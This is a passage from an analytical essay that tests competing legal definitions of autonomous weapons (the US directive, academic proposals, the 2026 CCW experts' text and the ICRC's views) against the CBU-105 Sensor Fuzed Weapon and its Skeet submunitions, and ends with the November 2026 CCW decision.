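One of these is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies over an area searching for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria. Its operator chooses the area and the type of target, but does not have to know of any particular radar.

A Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a radar already known to be there. A Skeet searches for no more than 8 seconds. The HARM flies over 30 times as long, and the Harpy about 1,200 times as long.

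Scharre and Horowitz concede that a loitering munition's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a guided munition's. The distinction then rests on search time and area, which are matters of degree, and they do not say how long a search must last for a munition to count as loitering. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon can be classified without such a threshold because it searches for far less time and over a far smaller area than the Harpy. A munition that searched for ten minutes would be much harder to classify.

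The directive's 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or seek further input. The 2012 text mentioned only the period. A Skeet cannot seek further input, but its self-destruction ends the search.

### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued in 2014 that munitions that lock on after launch make lethal decisions autonomously. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous, however advanced their sensors and algorithms become. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) quotes his conclusion that this classification is "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". Gubrud proposed calling a system autonomous "if it is operating without further human intervention".

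He objected to homing munitions in general, but the objection also applies to the Skeet. If forty Skeets fly over a dozen tanks, the Skeets' sensors and paths determine which tanks get hit, and no person has made that choice.

Scharre and Horowitz reply that if a homing sensor "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed for nearly 75 years and the debate about them is needless. They give the example of the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it, and after 400 metres the torpedo began to steer towards the noise of the propeller. The crew had chosen the ship, and the homing device corrected their aim.

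That reply is convincing for the torpedo but less so for the bomb, because the aircrew chooses a group of vehicles and the sensors determine which of them to attack. Pointing out that Gubrud's definition covers old weapons does not refute him, because he could accept that they are autonomous and still want stricter rules for new ones.

The loophole looks smaller since 2023. A robot sent to attack enemy soldiers in general would be pursuing a general class of targets, so it could no longer be called semi-autonomous. But a machine sent to find one particular tank battalion might still qualify as semi-autonomous, even with very advanced sensors.

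### Crootof's test of capability

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, thought Gubrud's definition too broad because it covers weapons with very different levels of human involvement. She defines an autonomous weapon system as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets", based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". Applying this general test to the Skeet takes two steps.

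The first question is whether the Skeet processes information or merely reacts to a trigger. Crootof calls an ordinary landmine automated because pressure sets it off. A mine that analysed the pressure to tell a child from a tank would have autonomous capabilities. The later Skeet, which checks heat and height against a stored profile, is more like the mine that analyses pressure. The original infrared-only Skeet is closer to the line between automated and autonomous, though it compared two wavelength bands. Crootof admits that critics could with some justification call this line arbitrary.

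The second step is to determine whether the Skeet selects targets independently. According to Crootof, a semi-autonomous weapon engages a particular target that a person has already selected, while an autonomous weapon may look for anything with certain characteristics. The Skeet's stored target profile is a set of characteristics, so the Skeet appears to be autonomous.

Crootof's test probably makes the bomb autonomous, although one of her illustrations might suggest otherwise. She treats the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as semi-autonomous when its owner picks a dirty patch of floor for it to clean, and as autonomous when it cleans the whole room. Choosing where the bomb's footprint falls looks rather like picking a patch of floor. But the owner wants the patch itself cleaned, whereas the crew wants to destroy vehicles somewhere inside the footprint, and the sensors have to find them.

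Scharre and Horowitz would answer that this looks too narrowly at the munition. They count the aircraft, its sensors and the targeting process as parts of the weapon system, so in their view a system whose crew has already found a tank column is not selecting targets independently. Crootof's definition of "weapon system" also includes personnel, which partly supports their answer. Taken too far, though, their reasoning would make the Harpy semi-autonomous as well, since people decide where to send it.

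Crootof treats how a military uses a weapon as a question for regulation, separate from whether the weapon is autonomous. A Roomba remains an autonomous robot even if its owner never uses the whole-room mode. She also criticizes a rival definition for depending on where a weapon operates, because that would make a ban impossible to enforce. A definition that depends on what the crew knows has a similar problem, because inspectors examining a bomb in a depot cannot find out what a future crew will know when it drops the bomb.

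### Three attacks with the same bomb

The difference between a test of use and a test of capability is easiest to see if crews drop identical CBU-105s in three situations.

In the first case, a crew sees a column of tanks on an empty road and aims the bomb at it. The crew has selected a particular formation, and the aiming procedures make it likely that only those tanks will be in the footprint. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive and according to Scharre and Horowitz.

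In the second case, a crew bombs a wood where commanders expect tanks but nobody has located any. Whether a human selected the target depends on what the crew and commanders know. They don't need to see the tanks, since Scharre and Horowitz accept that a pilot can select an enemy aircraft known only from radar data. If a drone had tracked a particular tank company into the wood a few minutes earlier, the crew could be said to have selected that company. If the commanders knew only that tanks often hide in such places, they selected an area and a general class of target. The sensors then do the same job as the Harpy's, over a much smaller area and for a much shorter time.

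The third crew has found and selected a column of tanks, but civilian trucks, which it has not selected, are driving among them. If a Skeet hits a truck, the directive would call that an "unintended engagement", which does not by itself make the weapon autonomous. It is harder to say whether the attack still fits the description of a fire-and-forget munition, which depends on keeping other targets out of the sensor's view. If the Skeet reliably rejects trucks, they do not count as targets for its sensor, and the description fits. If it cannot, the crew knows that the sensors may select vehicles the crew did not. The improved Skeet's wider set of targets and its warhead for softer vehicles are reasons to be cautious about assuming that it rejects trucks.

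| Attack | Test of use | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tank column the crew has seen | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Area where commanders only expect tanks | Autonomous, unless they know of a particular formation | Autonomous |
| Tank column mixed with civilian trucks | Semi-autonomous if procedures or sensors exclude the trucks; otherwise doubtful | Autonomous |

The right-hand column assumes that the Skeet passes Crootof's test. If it fails, all three entries change, because the bomb's capabilities are the same in each attack. That consistency is useful in a treaty, but it means that a careful attack on a visible column of vehicles gets the same label as a blind attack on a wood, so other rules have to deal with the difference.

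The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the system's intended use, so one blind attack would not necessarily change the bomb's official classification. But a separate rule requires combatant commanders, who direct US forces in the field, to get specific approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon in a way that falls outside the categories exempt from senior review. If the attack on the wood amounted to autonomous use, the commander would need that approval regardless of the bomb's classification.

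### Is the bomb an unguided munition?

All of this holds only if the directive applies to the bomb. The directive exempts "unguided munitions", mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually, but covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Its glossary does not define "guided" or "unguided".

Scharre and Horowitz borrow a definition of a guided munition as one that can correct its course after launch by homing on a target or an aim point. By that definition, a plain CBU-97 is unguided, because the canister falls freely and the Skeets cannot steer. The exemption for unguided munitions therefore seems to apply, even though the CBU-97's sensors select vehicles the same way a CBU-105's do.

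The directive most likely covers the CBU-105, because the crew drops it as one munition that is both guided and capable of selecting a target. Someone could argue that no single component does both, since the tail kit guides the bomb but the unguided Skeets select the targets. Scharre and Horowitz appear to have had this version in mind, since they cite Textron's brochure for the CBU-105.

A Skeet considered separately would be an unguided munition. But the Department of Defense wrote in 2012 that semi-autonomous weapon systems could include "sub-munitions" that work as such systems or as components of them. This suggests the department did not expect a submunition to fall outside the policy just because it was part of a larger weapon. The 2023 text omits the phrase but still covers semi-autonomous systems in general.

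The separate exemption for mines is weak evidence for a narrower reading of "unguided". Most mines cannot steer, so they would hardly need their own exemption if every munition that cannot steer were already exempt. "Unguided" might instead mean only ordinary bombs and shells that cannot select a target, in which case the policy would apply to the CBU-97 as well as the CBU-105. The plain wording still favors exempting the CBU-97. That result is odd, since the policy would still apply to the more accurate CBU-105, whose crew has more control over where the Skeets search.

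## Existing weapons and the search for an international definition

Governments face the same difficulty in talks on an international agreement. They discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and booby-traps. Any definition they adopt will determine whether existing weapons, such as the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, count as autonomous.

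A broad definition covers existing weapons such as the CBU-97 and relies on further rules to separate acceptable weapons and uses from unacceptable ones. It also stops a government from avoiding the rules by defining autonomy very narrowly. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) give the example of Britain, whose defense ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could state in 2017 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

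The drawback is that the rules then have to suit very different weapons, some of them old and widely used. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) mentions the Phalanx, a naval gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Governments that depend on such weapons are unlikely to accept strict rules for the whole category, and the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

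A narrow definition avoids that dispute, because states can accept tight controls on future weapons without giving up present ones. But it also gives each government a reason to seek wording that just excludes the weapons it already has, as many delegates tried to do when negotiating the ban on cluster munitions. Manufacturers could also approach the definition's threshold through small upgrades, for instance by making a munition search for slightly longer each time.

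### The experts' definition of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons, adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari quotes the report's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and must do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

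This wording is not binding. The group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could end up in a treaty or in something weaker. The day before adoption, France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, was still considering changes to paragraph 25 that afternoon. He later presented the report to the CCW's parties and recommended that they endorse the elements, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

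The Skeet easily meets the opening clause of the general test in paragraph 25, since it combines a warhead with a sensor and the electronics that connect them. It is less clear what else counts as part of the combination. A June 2026 draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues that the new wording, "operating together", could describe a much looser network, although In den Bosch said that it conveyed the same meaning. If Sari is right, a drone that found the tank column for the aircrew might count as part of the weapon system.

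Of the three functions, only selection is in doubt for the Skeet. Sari points out that to select ordinarily means to choose between alternatives, which a typical mine does not do because it merely reacts to whatever sets it off. Similarly, a Skeet fires when an object matches its stored profile, without comparing two tanks to pick the better target. But Sari accepts that the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars, selects its targets, because it searches an area, compares what it detects with a library of signatures and attacks a match. The Skeet does much the same in a few seconds, so it probably selects too, at least in the later version with the laser. A November 2024 draft had the words "identify and/or select", which would have made this doubt irrelevant.

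The reference to loss of life does not exclude the Skeet just because it looks for vehicles. Tanks normally have crews, and a slug that pierces the roof is likely to kill some of them. The word "capable" suggests that the clause covers weapons that can kill, not only attacks that do, so the same Skeet would probably qualify whether it hit an occupied tank or an abandoned one. The experts' December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had explicitly kept a system within the definition even if its users could employ it only to damage objects. Lundgren and Wood complain that the clause excludes very little, because even a weapon designed purely to hit equipment can kill people with falling debris.

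Nobody can intervene after the crew releases the bomb, so the last clause depends on whether choosing the target beforehand counts as intervention. The December draft covered a system even if a person had set the target's parameters. By June 2026, Sari reports, the draft also excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". Together, these rules would exclude a Skeet dropped on a column that the crew had found, but include an identical Skeet dropped on a wood where tanks might be hiding. That is close to the American approach. The main sentence of paragraph 25 contains neither rule. Read alone, it seems to cover the Skeet in both cases, because it depends on what the system can do.

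The difference between the column and the wood also matters under existing law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual object attacked, so an attacker who leaves a machine to find that object cannot fully meet the duty when activating the machine. A crew that has identified a column can verify its targets before release, whereas a crew bombing the wood would leave part of the verification to the Skeet's sensor and have no chance to correct a mistake.

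### Standard, demanding and modular definitions

Philosophers of technology Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood divide existing definitions into two groups. One, which they call the "standard" view, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. They attribute this view to the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars.

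Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view covers too much. Taken literally, it could include combat dogs, human soldiers, or a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They also point out that a definition based on what a weapon can do would exempt a broken weapon from regulation until someone repaired it. The Skeet falls under the standard view, along with the anti-radiation missiles and landmines that Lundgren and Wood list. The American version is narrower than their summary suggests because it has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons.

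"Demanding" definitions add further requirements. The main example is a 2022 definition by the researchers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They describe an autonomous weapon system as an "artificial agent" that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a dynamic environment, without another agent's direct intervention. To qualify, it must also be deployed to exert kinetic force on a physical object or person and be able to identify, select or attack the target by itself.

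Lundgren and Wood criticize almost every part of this definition. They think agency implies responsibility, which no existing machine can bear, so the definition would apply only to machines in science fiction. The requirement of kinetic force excludes cyber and electronic attacks. And because the definition depends on the purpose of a deployment, an armed drone would not count as an autonomous weapon when its users sent it out only to observe.

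Their most serious complaint is that the definition requires autonomous weapons to be able to modify themselves, which would make them illegal because nobody could test them adequately before use. This seems overstated, since Taddeo and Blanchard write only that a system "may also" be able to change the rules governing its behavior. The definition does require the ability to change internal states, but a fairly simple device might have that.

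The Skeet is a good example of such a device. It arms itself once it spins fast enough, and switches from searching to firing when it detects a matching signal. If these steps count as changes of internal state in pursuit of a goal, the Skeet meets the definition, because it also attacks physical objects unaided. But it follows a fixed sequence of triggers, which looks more like automation than agency, so the more natural reading of the definition excludes it. The former British definition would certainly exclude it, since a Skeet does not understand anyone's intent.

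Lundgren and Wood propose keeping the core of the standard view as a base definition and adding descriptors for particular purposes. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated and if working properly, "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". The Skeet fits this definition because the crew gives its input only before the search. The descriptors specify the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether the weapon's designers meant it to be lethal, and whether it targets people or equipment. With these added, the Skeet is a lethal anti-materiel weapon with limited autonomy in the last steps of an attack.

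That description is more informative than a yes or no. Lundgren and Wood recognize that an anti-materiel weapon can be lethal by design if it destroys vehicles with people in them. The experts' phrase "loss of life" does not distinguish this case from an attack on people as such. The Skeet's smaller projectiles, which can also hit people near the vehicle, are harder to classify. The scheme only describes weapons, and Lundgren and Wood deliberately take no position on which should be legal, so negotiators would still have to decide which combinations of descriptors to ban.

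### The Red Cross approach

The ICRC accepts a broad definition and wants strict limits on the weapons it covers. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. The ICRC also proposed banning systems that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. Under its proposal, other systems could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

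Earlier drafts included that last restriction, but the chair's text left it out. The ICRC defends it with the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object. Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, and on the situations in which armies use it, such as allowing its use only where no civilians are present.

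The Sensor Fuzed Weapon would satisfy several of these general limits. A vehicle triggers the Skeet, so the ban on targeting people would not apply despite the crew inside. Tanks are military objectives by nature. Trucks are a problem because the Skeet may not be able to tell an army truck from a civilian one.

The Skeet's eight-second search would probably satisfy any limit on duration. A limit on area would have to apply to the whole attack, since the sixteen bombs dropped near Kirkuk covered up to 112 hectares if their footprints did not overlap. A limit on situations would allow a strike on a tank column on an empty road but not on one moving through civilian traffic. Under this approach the bomb could count as an autonomous weapon and still have lawful uses, so there is much less reason to exclude it from the definition.

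### Could drafters copy the cluster munitions treaty?

Several of the ICRC's limits depend on the circumstances of an attack, whereas the exclusion in the Convention on Cluster Munitions depends mostly on features of the weapon, such as the number and weight of its submunitions. According to Sari, existing treaties define only specific categories of weapons, such as chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Autonomy is harder to define this way because missiles, mines, guns and drones can all have it.

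Drafters could still set physical limits, for example by exempting munitions that search for less than a minute and cover less than 10 hectares. This would exempt the Sensor Fuzed Weapon but not the Harpy, and drafters wouldn't have to define "select". But an army might be able to lengthen a drone's search with a software update, which can't change a Skeet's weight. A limit on each munition, like the cluster treaty's limit on numbers, also wouldn't stop an army from using many at once.

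Under the cluster treaty, a submunition's ability to detect and engage a single target counts in its favor because it makes the weapon less indiscriminate, but in the CCW talks the same ability brings a weapon within the definition of an autonomous weapon. The SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery shells, which the cluster treaty permits partly because of their sensors, could therefore count as autonomous weapons under paragraph 25. The two approaches are compatible, since a weapon can be more precise than a bomblet and still need rules about where people use it. But because they treat this ability differently, drafters could not simply copy the cluster treaty's exclusion. They could usefully borrow its structure, in which a weapon must meet every condition to escape the ban.

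### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

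The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the parties did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, but the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

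Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Thöni said negotiators should use the next stage to work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which weapons governments can regulate without forbidding them. That division would let negotiators cover the Sensor Fuzed Weapon without banning it, but a government that wanted its existing weapons left out altogether could still withhold consensus.
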